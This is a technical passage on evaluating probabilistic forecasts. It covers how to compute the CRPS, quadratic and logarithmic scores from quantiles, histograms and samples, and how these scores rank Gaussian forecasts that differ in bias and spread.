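The choice also depends on what is being evaluated. The fair version estimates the quality of the underlying distribution, and the ordinary version scores the ensemble that users receive. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a global weather model, uses the ordinary version because it evaluates the ensemble users receive and because the ensemble's members are not independent. It notes that the two versions differ little at around 50 members.

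### Quantiles and intervals

The quantile $q_\tau$ is the value that the outcome stays at or below with forecast probability $\tau$. The pinball loss grades one quantile:

$$2\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q_\tau\} - \tau\big)\,(q_\tau - y).$$

The loss for the forecast's quantile at level $\tau$ is $2\tau$ per unit of distance if the outcome is above the quantile and $2(1-\tau)$ per unit if it is below. The CRPS is the integral of this loss over all levels $\tau$ from 0 to 1. Some definitions leave out the factor of 2, which halves the score.

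*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted. The hub collected 23 quantiles from each team, consisting of a median and the endpoints of 11 central prediction intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is the width $u - l$ plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The 80 percent interval of $N(20, 2^2)$ runs from 17.44 to 22.56 °C, so an outcome of 23 °C scores $5.13 + 10 \times 0.437 = 9.50$.

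The weighted interval score combines the intervals with the absolute error of the median:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - q_{0.5}| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With $K$ intervals, this equals the plain average of the $2K+1$ pinball losses. It approximates the CRPS well when there are many evenly spaced levels. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) reports that the approximation is very good with more than 20 quantiles.

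The hub's 23 levels are not evenly spaced because they include extra levels at 1, 2.5, 97.5 and 99 percent. For $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, the average of the 23 losses is 1.75 °C, while the exact CRPS is 1.99 °C. The average is too low because the four extra levels have small losses here but count as much as the rest. Weighting each loss by half the distance between its neighbouring levels, with 0 and 1 as the endpoints, gives 1.99 °C (worked calculations).

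This matters little if all forecasts use the same quantiles. Bracher and colleagues found that the average weighted interval score and the average CRPS agreed almost perfectly across 26 influenza models. It matters more if a comparison scores ensembles with one formula and quantile forecasts with another, as *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does.

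Density-based scores are harder to compute from quantiles. The average density between two neighbouring quantiles is the difference in probability divided by the difference in temperature. In the example, the 90 and 95 percent quantiles are 22.56 and 23.29 °C, so the estimated density around the outcome is 0.069, compared with a true density of 0.065. Applying this approximation to all 23 quantiles gives a quadratic score of 0.003, compared with an exact score of 0.0115.

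The logarithmic score has a worse problem in the tails, because the analyst has to assume a density beyond the outermost quantiles, and outcomes that fall there weigh heavily in the average score. Bracher and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated model, scored on some 50 US states, would have about one outcome a week outside its 98 percent intervals. The quadratic score is less affected, because an outcome in the far tail gets about the same score whether the forecast density there is small or zero.

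### Histograms

A histogram gives a probability $p_k$ to each bin of width $w_k$. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the density there is $p_k/w_k$, and when the outcome lands in bin $j$,

$$\mathrm{QS} = \sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{w_k} - \frac{2p_j}{w_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LogS} = -\ln\frac{p_j}{w_j}.$$

In a histogram forecast, the cumulative function $F$ rises linearly across each bin. If $F$ rises from $F_a$ to $F_b$ across a bin of width $w$ below the outcome, that bin adds $w(F_a^2 + F_aF_b + F_b^2)/3$ to the CRPS. For bins above the outcome, $1-F$ replaces $F$ in this expression. The bin that contains the outcome is split at the outcome, and each part is computed separately.

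Suppose a forecast gives a probability of 0.5 to 16–20 °C, 0.3 to 20–22 °C and 0.2 to 22–26 °C, and the outcome is 23 °C. If each bin's probability is spread evenly across the bin, the quadratic score is 0.0175, the logarithmic score is 3.00 and the CRPS is 1.90 °C. Placing each bin's probability at its centre instead, as Bracher and colleagues did for the influenza forecasts, gives a CRPS of 2.07 °C. The two versions converge as the bins narrow, but only the evenly spread version has a density.

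In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) interpolate between bins for some models. They divide each bin's probability by its width and treat the result as the density at the bin's centre. They then interpolate onto 200 evenly spaced points and rescale the curve to an area of 1, because interpolation does not preserve the total probability.

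### Making a density from samples

A sample has no density, so we have to estimate one before computing the quadratic score. Kernel density estimation replaces each draw with a Gaussian density of width $h$, called the bandwidth, and averages these densities.

The effect of the bandwidth has a closed form if the draws come from $N(m, s^2)$. On average, the integral term of the quadratic score becomes

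$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\left[\frac{1}{Nh} + \frac{1 - 1/N}{\sqrt{s^2 + h^2}}\right].$$

The first part comes from pairing each bell with itself, and it grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The second part errs in the opposite direction because smoothing increases the forecast's standard deviation from $s$ to $\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$. The table gives the average estimate for draws from $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, for which the exact score is 0.0115 (worked calculations).

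| Bandwidth (°C) | 50 draws | 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.016 | −0.019 |
| 3 | −0.078 | −0.078 |

More draws remove the error caused by a narrow bandwidth but not the error caused by a wide one. The wide bandwidths improve the score here because they raise the density at 23 °C, which is far from the centre of the forecast. A common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth to $h = 1.06\,\hat\sigma N^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the draws. This gives about 0.97 °C for 50 draws and 0.39 °C for 5,000.

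Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by $N(N-1)$, as in the fair CRPS, corrects the average estimate at small bandwidths. With $h = 0.05$ and 50 draws, the average falls from 0.121 to 0.011. But individual estimates remain very noisy, because about half of 50-draw samples have no draw within 0.1 °C of the outcome. Binning the draws involves the same trade-off, and bins of width $w$ add roughly $1/(Nw)$ to the quadratic score.

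Smoothing only the forecast also creates an incentive to misreport. If the true distribution is $N(20, 2^2)$ and the evaluator smooths a large sample with a bandwidth of 1 °C, the best forecast has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73 °C, because smoothing widens it to 2 °C. A Gaussian kernel score avoids this incentive by smoothing the outcome by the same amount as the forecast, and computing it requires only averages over pairs of draws.

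The logarithmic score is even more sensitive to the bandwidth. If the nearest of 50 draws lies 2 °C from the outcome and the others are much further away, the score is about 12 with a bandwidth of 0.5 °C and about 35 with a bandwidth of 0.25 °C (worked calculation).

In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) studied how to compute scores for Bayesian models, whose forecasts usually come as thousands of simulated draws. They call an approximation consistent if its divergence from the model's exact forecast distribution goes to zero as the number of draws grows. Using the draws directly is consistent for the CRPS whenever the forecast has a finite mean. Their proof that kernel estimates are consistent for the logarithmic score needs strict conditions, including a bounded range of outcomes.

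They then ran 1,000 simulations with a known Student's t distribution as the exact forecast. Kernel estimates gave highly variable results under the logarithmic score, even with large samples, but did about as well as the raw draws under the CRPS. Fitting a single Gaussian to the draws did not converge to the right answer under either score. Fitting a Gaussian also turns the logarithmic score into a score of the forecast's mean and variance alone, which is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) adds that a Gaussian fitted to a small ensemble has a biased logarithmic score, which can rank a poor forecast with many members above a better one with few.

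The best method in the simulations used the parameters behind the draws. In many Bayesian models, each simulated set of parameters implies a known distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Averaging those distributions gives a smooth forecast with no bandwidth to choose. Under the logarithmic score, 50 such parameter draws outperformed a kernel estimate from 20,000 draws, and 150 were enough under the CRPS.

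Krüger and colleagues did not test the quadratic score, but the same method suits it. For an average of Gaussians, $\int p^2$ is the density of $N(0, \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$ at $\mu_i - \mu_j$, averaged over all pairs $i$ and $j$. When this method is available, there is little reason to smooth the draws.

### Point masses and repeated values

Some forecasts, such as those for rainfall, give a positive probability to a single value. Suppose a forecast gives 0.4 to exactly 0 mm and spreads the other 0.6 evenly between 0 and 10 mm. The CRPS is 1.20 mm if the day is dry and 1.70 mm if 5 mm falls.

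The point mass at 0 mm makes the density infinite there, so the density-based scores fail. Replacing the point mass with a narrow bin doesn't solve the problem, because how much the dry days count then depends on the arbitrary bin width. In worked calculations, a bin 0.1 mm wide gives a quadratic score of −6.4 on a dry day and 1.5 on a day with 5 mm, while a bin 0.01 mm wide gives −64 and 16.

Repeated values cause the same trouble. Ensemble members often tie after rounding, and a model may report the same number for several quantiles, which implies an infinite density at that number. In their benchmark, Landsgesell and colleagues smooth such ties only for density-based scores and compute the CRPS from the original forecasts. When outcomes are rounded, for example to whole degrees, a forecast with narrow enough spikes at the rounded values can get an arbitrarily low quadratic score. Scoring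 the probability of each one-degree bin instead avoids this.

### Software

The R package scoringRules computes the CRPS and the logarithmic score for named distributions and for samples. For samples, it uses the raw draws for the CRPS by default and a kernel density estimate for the logarithmic score. For distributions with point masses, such as a Gaussian with its negative values moved to zero, it computes only the CRPS. Jordan and colleagues demonstrate the package on forecasts of US economic growth for the four quarters of 2014, with 20,000 draws. The scores from averaging the Gaussians and from using the draws differed by at most 0.011 for the CRPS and 0.04 for the logarithmic score.

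The Python package scoringrules, by Francesco Zanetta and Sam Allen, has several CRPS estimators for ensembles, and the user must select the fair one by name. It also has the Gaussian kernel score.

Neither package's documentation describes a function for the quadratic score of a density, so users will probably have to write their own. The names can be confusing, because the scoringrules documentation uses "quadratic score" for the Brier score for yes-or-no events, and Bracher and colleagues use "QS" for the pinball loss. Izbicki and Rodrigues call the quadratic score of a density the "CDE loss", for conditional density estimation, and ScoringBench implements it under that name.

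### Signs of a faulty computation

A good first test is to run the code on $N(20, 2^2)$ with an outcome of 23 °C and compare the results with 1.99, 0.0115 and 2.74. After that, several symptoms point to particular mistakes:

- The score shifts when the bin width, bandwidth or integration grid changes. If the ranking of the forecasts shifts too, the comparison depends on the smoothing.
- The CRPS is negative. Neither the ordinary nor the fair version can be, whatever the members and the outcome. A negative quadratic score is normal.
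- The CRPS stops growing as the outcome moves away from the forecast. The integration grid probably ends before it reaches the outcome.
- The CRPS of a single-valued forecast differs from its absolute error. If it is exactly half, the pinball loss is missing its factor of 2.
- Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit does something other than multiply the CRPS by 1.8, divide the quadratic score by 1.8 and add 0.59 to the logarithmic score. A common cause is using bin probabilities as densities without dividing by the width.
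- The density-based scores are infinite or undefined. Look for tied quantiles, bins of zero width, or an ensemble whose members are all equal, which makes the rule-of-thumb bandwidth zero.

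## Ranking Gaussian forecasts of the same outcome

Suppose two forecasters issue Gaussian distributions for the same quantity. One gets the mean slightly wrong, and the other gets the mean right but misjudges the spread. Over a long record, any proper score ranks them by its divergence between each forecast and the true distribution. For Gaussians, the divergences for the CRPS and the quadratic score have short formulas, so we can work out exactly when the two scores agree.

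In this section the true distribution is $N(0,1)$ and the forecast is $N(d, s^2)$, so $d$ is the bias and $s$ is the spread. If the true standard deviation is $\tau$ instead of 1, $d$ and $s$ are the bias and spread divided by $\tau$. For example, if the true airport temperature follows $N(15, 2^2)$, a forecast of $N(15.4, 2^2)$ has $d = 0.2$ and $s = 1$. The CRPS divergence is then $\tau$ times the value given here, the quadratic divergence is $1/\tau$ times the value given here, and the logarithmic divergence does not change.

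### The three divergences

For the CRPS, start from the formula with average distances. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the forecast, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent draws from the truth. The expected score of the forecast is $\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, and the score entropy is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$. The difference $X - Y$ is Gaussian with mean $d$ and variance $1+s^2$. The difference $X - X'$ has mean 0 and variance $2s^2$, which gives an average absolute size of $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. For $Y - Y'$ the figure is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$. The divergence is therefore

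$$D_{\mathrm{CRPS}} = \mathbb{E}\big|N(d,\,1+s^2)\big| - \frac{1+s}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where, writing $v = 1+s^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}|N(d,v)| = \sqrt{\frac{2v}{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2v} + d\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right) - 1\right).$$

For the quadratic score, expand $\int (p-q)^2$ into $\int p^2 + \int q^2 - 2\int pq$. The two squared terms are $1/(2s\sqrt{\pi})$ and $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$. The overlap $\int pq$ is the density of $X - Y$ at zero, so

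$$D_{\mathrm{QS}} = \frac{1+1/s}{2\sqrt{\pi}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(1+s^2)}}\;e^{-d^2/2(1+s^2)}.$$

The logarithmic divergence is the average of $\ln q(Y) - \ln p(Y)$ over the truth. Since $(Y-d)^2$ averages $1+d^2$, this comes to

$$D_{\mathrm{LogS}} = \ln s + \frac{1+d^2}{2s^2} - \frac12.$$

The table applies these formulas to nine forecasts (worked calculations).

| Bias $d$ | Spread $s$ | CRPS | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
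|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0113 | 0.0056 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.0051 | 0.0064 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.0063 | 0.0117 | 0.058 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0.318 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.807 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.065 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.443 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.368 | 2.807 |

### Where the rankings agree

If two forecasts have the same spread, the one with the smaller bias scores better under all three rules, whether or not that spread is correct. With $s$ fixed, the derivative of the CRPS divergence with respect to $d$ is $2\Phi(d/\sqrt{v}) - 1$, which is positive for $d > 0$. The quadratic divergence subtracts an exponential term that shrinks as $d$ grows, and the logarithmic divergence increases with $d^2$.

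The scores also give the same ranking to two unbiased forecasts that are both too wide or both too narrow. When $d = 0$, the CRPS divergence increases with $s$ exactly when $2s^2 > 1+s^2$, that is, when $s > 1$. The quadratic divergence increases when $2\sqrt{2}\,s^3 > (1+s^2)^{3/2}$, and raising both sides to the power 2/3 gives the same condition. The logarithmic divergence has slope $1/s - 1/s^3$, which also changes sign at $s = 1$. So a spread of 1.2 beats a spread of 2, and 0.8 beats 0.5, under all three scores.

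Scoring rules can also agree more generally when one forecaster has more information than the other. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) says that one forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every proper score. Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that if two forecasters each issue the exact distribution implied by what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed forecaster dominates. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and one forecaster has seen a signal that reduces the remaining standard deviation to 0.6, while the other always issues $N(0,1)$. The better-informed forecaster has an expected CRPS of 0.339 against 0.564, a quadratic score of −0.470 against −0.282 and a logarithmic score of 0.908 against 1.419 (worked calculations). The result has limited practical use because few forecasts are exactly right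 given their information, and rival forecasters usually know different things.

### A small bias against a small spread error

The CRPS and the quadratic score can rank two forecasts in opposite order. Suppose one forecast has a bias of 0.2 and the correct spread, and the other is unbiased with a spread of 1.2. For the airport, these are $N(15.4, 2^2)$ and $N(15, 2.4^2)$. The CRPS divergence of the biased forecast is more than twice that of the wide one, 0.0113 against 0.0051. But the biased forecast has the smaller divergence under the quadratic score, 0.0056 against 0.0064, and under the logarithmic score, 0.020 against 0.030.

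The reason becomes clear once both errors are small. Write $s = 1 + e$. Moving the mean by $d$ changes the density by about $-d\,q'(x)$, and widening it by $e$ changes the density by about $e\,q''(x)$. The cumulative function is the integral of the density, so it changes by $-d\,q(x) + e\,q'(x)$. Now square and integrate. The cross terms vanish, because each is the product of an odd function and an even one. The results are

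$$D_{\mathrm{CRPS}} \approx d^2\!\int q^2 + e^2\!\int (q')^2 = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\Big(d^2 + \tfrac12 e^2\Big),$$

$$D_{\mathrm{QS}} \approx d^2\!\int (q')^2 + e^2\!\int (q'')^2 = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{\pi}}\Big(d^2 + \tfrac32 e^2\Big),$$

$$D_{\mathrm{LogS}} \approx \tfrac12\big(d^2 + 2e^2\big).$$

The logarithmic line uses the approximation from the comparison of penalties, half the integral of the squared density gap divided by the true density.

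A small bias changes a Gaussian density roughly in proportion to its first derivative, raising one side and lowering the other. A small spread error changes it roughly in proportion to its second derivative, so a forecast that is too wide has too little density in the middle and too much on both sides. As seen from the frequency weights, the CRPS discounts such finer features, so it penalizes spread errors less, relative to biases, than the quadratic score does.

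Only the coefficient of $e^2$ matters for ranking. A forecast with bias $d$ and the right spread beats an unbiased forecast with spread error $e$ when $d^2$ is below $0.5e^2$ under the CRPS, $1.5e^2$ under the quadratic score and $2e^2$ under the logarithmic score. The CRPS and the quadratic score therefore rank the two forecasts differently when $d^2$ is between $0.5e^2$ and $1.5e^2$. In the airport example both errors are 0.2, so $d^2/e^2$ is 1, in the middle of that range. The same rule applies to forecasts with both kinds of error if $d^2$ is replaced by the extra squared bias of one forecast and $e^2$ by the extra squared spread error of the other.

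These approximations are already noticeably inaccurate at a spread error of 0.2. For a spread of 1.2, the small-error law gives a quadratic divergence of 0.0085, while the exact value is 0.0064. The next table uses the exact formulas to find the bias that produces the same divergence as a given spread error (worked calculations).

| Spread of an unbiased forecast | Equivalent bias, CRPS | Equivalent bias, quadratic | Equivalent bias, logarithmic |
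|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

When the competing forecast has the correct spread, the CRPS and the quadratic score rank the two forecasts differently if the competing forecast's bias falls between the two corresponding entries. This range is fairly small for forecasts that are too wide and large for forecasts that are much too narrow. For example, with a bias of 0.7 against a spread of 0.5, the narrow forecast has about a third of the biased forecast's divergence under the CRPS (0.046 against 0.135) but twice as much under the quadratic score (0.133 against 0.065).

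The quadratic score and the logarithmic score can rank forecasts differently. Between a forecast with a spread of 1.2 and one with a bias of 0.23, the CRPS and the quadratic score both favor the wide forecast, while the logarithmic score favors the biased one.

### The best spread for a biased forecast

A forecaster whose mean is off can recover part of the loss by widening the forecast. The spread that minimises the CRPS divergence at a fixed bias $d$ solves

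$$\frac{2s^2}{1+s^2}\,e^{-d^2/(1+s^2)} = 1,$$

and for the logarithmic score the solution is simply $s = \sqrt{1+d^2}$. The square of that spread is the mean squared error of the forecast mean, which is what a sensible forecaster would report if the bias could not be removed. The quadratic score leads to a longer equation that needs a numerical solution. The values below come from solving all three (worked calculations).

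| Bias | Best spread, CRPS | Best spread, quadratic | Best spread, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 2.76 | 2.24 |

For a small bias $d$, all three scores give a best spread of about $1 + d^2/2$. As the bias grows, their best spreads differ more, and the quadratic score's becomes the largest. Its penalty for a misplaced forecast levels off, so at a large bias there is more to gain from widening the forecast to reduce $\int p^2$.

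In the table of divergences, when two forecasts both have a bias of 1, the one with twice the correct spread scores better than the one with the correct spread under all three scores. The extra spread partly makes up for the misplaced mean.

### Too wide against too narrow

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, but one has twice the true spread and the other has half of it. The CRPS divergence is 0.092 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one, while the quadratic divergences are 0.066 and 0.133. The narrow forecast therefore ranks better under the CRPS and the wide one under the quadratic score, in each case by a factor of exactly two.

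They follow from the symmetry of the two divergences and from a scaling law. Stretching the forecast and the truth together by a factor $\sigma$ keeps the gap between the cumulative functions at the same height but makes it $\sigma$ times as wide, so the CRPS divergence is multiplied by $\sigma$. The same stretch divides the densities by $\sigma$, and so their squared gap by $\sigma^2$, but makes the gap $\sigma$ times as wide, so the quadratic divergence is divided by $\sigma$.

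Let $G_\sigma$ be the true distribution $G$ stretched by $\sigma > 1$, and write $D(\text{forecast}, \text{truth})$ for the divergence. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The wide forecast has divergence $D(G_\sigma, G)$.
2. By symmetry, this equals $D(G, G_\sigma)$, the divergence of a forecast $G$ when the truth is $G_\sigma$. Such a forecast is too narrow by a factor of $\sigma$.
3. Shrinking both distributions by $\sigma$ turns that pair into the forecast $G_{1/\sigma}$ and the truth $G$. By the scaling law, $D(G, G_\sigma)$ equals $\sigma\,D(G_{1/\sigma}, G)$ under the CRPS and $D(G_{1/\sigma}, G)/\sigma$ under the quadratic score.

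So the wide forecast always has $\sigma$ times the CRPS divergence of the narrow one, and $1/\sigma$ times its quadratic divergence. (The same scaling law is why, as Waghmare and Ziegel report, the CRPS gives extra weight in an average to outcomes from more dispersed distributions.)

The argument doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape. It holds for any distribution with a finite mean under the CRPS, and for any density with a finite $\int p^2$ under the quadratic score, symmetric or not. For example, suppose a waiting time is exponential with a mean of 1, and two forecasters issue exponential distributions with means of 2 and 0.5. Their CRPS divergences are 1/6 and 1/12, and their quadratic divergences are 1/12 and 1/6 (worked calculations), so the two scores rank the forecasters in opposite orders on average.

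The theorem applies only when the two forecasts are wrong by the same ratio, with spreads of $\sigma$ and $1/\sigma$. If they are wrong by the same amount instead, with spreads of 1.2 and 0.8, the CRPS also favors the wide forecast, 0.0051 against 0.0063. A forecast with half the true spread ties with one that has a spread of 1.66 under the CRPS, 3.21 under the quadratic score and 3.55 under the logarithmic score (worked calculations). The CRPS therefore tolerates a narrow forecast far more than the other two scores do, but does not always favor one.

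The forecasts must also have the same shape as the true distribution and be centered correctly. A shared bias can reverse the CRPS ranking. For spreads of 2 and 0.5, the narrow forecast ranks first until the shared bias reaches about 0.51. With a bias of 1, the wide forecast ranks first, and its expected CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution by 0.267, compared with 0.381 for the narrow forecast. The quadratic score favors the wide forecast even without bias, and the bias increases its lead.

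### The logarithmic score and its exceptions

Stretching both distributions by the same factor leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the divergence of the logarithmic score, unchanged because the ratio of the two densities stays the same. If this divergence were also symmetric, a forecast that is too wide by some factor would have the same expected score as one that is too narrow by that factor. It is not symmetric, so which forecast scores better depends on the shape of the distribution.

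For Gaussians, the divergence of the narrow forecast exceeds that of the wide one by

$$\frac12\left(\sigma^2 - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) - 2\ln\sigma.$$

This difference is zero at $\sigma = 1$ and has slope $(\sigma^2-1)^2/\sigma^3$, which is positive for every larger $\sigma$. The logarithmic score therefore always favors the wide Gaussian, in contrast to the CRPS. The same contrast appears in rankings of COVID-19 and retail-sales forecasts. The logarithmic score also favors the larger scale for the Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions. For the exponential waiting time, the divergence is 0.193 for the forecast with a mean of 2 and 0.307 for the forecast with a mean of 0.5.

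One exception is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. Its divergence, $\ln\big((1+\sigma)^2/4\sigma\big)$, is the same for $\sigma$ and $1/\sigma$, so the two forecasts tie.

In the inverse gamma family the preference reverses, and the logarithmic score favors underestimating the scale. An inverse gamma variable is the reciprocal of a gamma variable, and the logarithmic divergence does not change when forecast and truth undergo the same smooth transformation. Taking the reciprocal also inverts the scale, so overestimating the scale of the gamma variable corresponds to underestimating the scale of its reciprocal. For the reciprocal of the waiting time, the divergence is 0.307 when the forecast scale is twice the true scale and 0.193 when it is half.

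Bias has a similar exception. A forecast with the right shape and spread gets the same CRPS and quadratic divergence whether it is too high or too low by a given amount, whatever its shape. With the logarithmic score, this is guaranteed only for symmetric shapes. Shifting the exponential forecast down by 0.1 gives a logarithmic divergence of 0.1, but shifting it up by 0.1 makes the divergence infinite because the forecast then gives zero density to waiting times below 0.1.

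### Reversing an error in the density

Machete found that the CRPS and the quadratic score are indifferent to the sign of a density error. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) seems to contradict this. It compares $N(0, \sigma^2)$ with $N(0, 1/\sigma^2)$ when the truth is $N(0,1)$, and finds that the CRPS favors the narrow forecast while the quadratic and logarithmic scores favor the wide one. Machete's result would require ties under the CRPS and the quadratic score if too wide and too narrow were opposite errors.

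Machete compares two forecast densities with opposite errors, $q + \gamma$ and $q - \gamma$, where $q$ is the true density. Both have quadratic divergence $\int \gamma^2$, and their cumulative errors differ only in sign, so their CRPS divergences are equal too. Gaussians with half and twice the true spread do not have opposite errors in this sense. If the true density is standard normal, it is 0.399 at zero, where the wide forecast is 0.199 too low and the narrow forecast is 0.399 too high.

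The real mirror image of a forecast $p$ is $2q - p$, which reverses its error. For the wide forecast, this is negative at 3 standard deviations, so it isn't a probability density. For the narrow forecast, it is a valid density that is zero at the centre, where the true density is highest, and has two peaks at about ±0.96. The CRPS and the quadratic score give this twin-peaked forecast the same divergences as the narrow Gaussian, 0.046 and 0.133 respectively. The logarithmic score gives it a divergence of 0.71, against 0.81 for the narrow Gaussian, and so ranks the twin-peaked forecast higher (worked calculations).

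Machete's theorem about the logarithmic score does not cover this pair. He assumes an error that raises the density on one side of a central point and lowers it by the same amount at the mirror-image points on the other side, and a true distribution with at least as much density on the side the error raises. Under these conditions, the logarithmic score favors the forecast with the opposite error, the more uncertain of the two. If the true distribution is symmetric about that point, the two forecasts tie.

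The spherical score, a third density-based rule equal to $-p(y)/\sqrt{\int p^2}$, favors the less uncertain forecast under the same conditions, but in Du's example the two forecasts tie. For a fixed truth, the expected score depends only on the angle between the forecast and true densities, treated as vectors. Stretching both distributions by the same factor does not change that angle, so a forecast twice as wide as the truth and one half as wide make the same angle with it.

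Machete also shows that the logarithmic score can favor the forecast with the larger error. In the earlier example, where the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.88 is closer to the truth than a forecast of 0.5 and gets the better expected Brier score. But its logarithmic divergence is 0.115, against 0.082 for the forecast of 0.5, and lower is better. The same is true of any forecast between about 0.858 and 0.9 (worked calculations).

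Du adds in a footnote that the Gaussian example does not show that any of these scores prefers wider or narrower forecasts in general, and the spreads of 1.2 and 0.8 show that this caution is sound. The scaling argument establishes a narrower result. If two forecasts have the correct location and shape, but one spread is too large and the other too small by the same ratio, the CRPS and the quadratic score each have a fixed preference between them.

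### Separating bias from spread in a CRPS difference

A divergence is a single number, so it does not identify the error that produced it. A high CRPS may come from bias, from too much or too little spread, or from an ensemble member that is occasionally very wrong, according to *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Gaussian formulas can be used to split the divergence by type of error.

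Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, divide the CRPS divergence (which they call the Cramér distance) into a shift part and a dispersion part by comparing the central intervals of the two distributions. For Gaussians, with the truth at $N(0,1)$, the dispersion part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{1+s}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

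which is the divergence of an unbiased forecast with the same spread. The shift part is the rest. They prove that, for symmetric distributions of the same shape, theirs is the only split in which the dispersion part ignores a change of location, each part is positive only when the matching parameter differs, and exchanging the two distributions simply reverses the signs of the errors.

For a forecast with a bias of 1 and a spread of 2, the CRPS divergence is 0.267. An unbiased forecast with the same spread has a divergence of 0.092, which leaves 0.175 for the bias. The same bias contributes 0.271 when the spread is correct, so it adds less to the CRPS divergence when the forecast is too wide. The same subtraction splits the quadratic divergence into 0.034 for the bias and 0.066 for the spread. The spread accounts for 34 percent of the CRPS divergence and 66 percent of the quadratic divergence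 (worked calculations).

Resin and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussians, dispersion's share of the Cramér distance is never larger than its share of the plain area between the two cumulative functions. In the example, dispersion accounts for 68 percent of that area. They applied both measures to 29 climate models, comparing simulated and observed monthly maximum temperatures for European summers from 1979 to 2005. The models' distributions were consistently wider than the observed ones, and for some models the extra width made up a substantial part of the area between the curves. In the Cramér distance the dispersion parts were largely negligible and the ranking mostly reflected bias, so it did little to penalise excess spread.

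The split also works for one outcome. The dispersion part is the CRPS the forecast would have received if the outcome had landed on its median, and the shift part is the remainder. For $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, the CRPS of 1.99 °C divides into 0.47 for dispersion and 1.52 for shift (worked calculation). For a single outcome, the dispersion part does not indicate error, since even the true distribution has one.

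Real records contain a different forecast each day, so there is no single truth to plug into the formulas. Martin Leutbecher and Thomas Haiden of ECMWF get around this by working with the errors of the ensemble mean. In their approximation the errors are Gaussian with average $b$ and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and the ensemble spread $\sigma$ is the same every day. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, derive an expected CRPS that amounts to

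$$\varepsilon\left[D_{\mathrm{CRPS}}\!\left(\frac{b}{\varepsilon}, \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{CRPS}}(d, s)$ is the Gaussian divergence derived at the start of this section, taken at $d = b/\varepsilon$ and $s = \sigma/\varepsilon$. An ensemble with no bias and a spread equal to $\varepsilon$ scores $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\pi}$. The assumption of constant spread looks severe, since forecasters know that some days are harder than others, but the approximation worked well for medium-range forecasts of temperature and other variables in the upper air.

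They use this formula to divide the change in CRPS between two forecast systems into three parts. They switch $\varepsilon$ from its old value to its new one, then do the same for the ratio of spread to error and then the ratio of bias to error, recording how much the approximate CRPS changes at each step. These changes add up exactly to the total change, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps.

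Leutbecher and Haiden's *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* applies this to an upgrade of ECMWF's forecasting system. The upgrade improved many forecasts but made the CRPS several percent worse for five-day forecasts of tropical temperature at the 250 hPa pressure level, high in the troposphere. A change in bias accounted for 86 percent of the deterioration, larger errors in the ensemble mean for 14 percent, and spread for less than 0.1 percent. The bias changed by less than 0.1 K, which was enough to worsen the CRPS this much because the bias was already about as large as the standard deviation of the errors. At that size, the CRPS divergence rises steeply with bias. Raising the bias from 0 to 0.1 standard deviations increases the expected CRPS by 0.5 percent, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 increases it by 6.5 percent (worked calculations).

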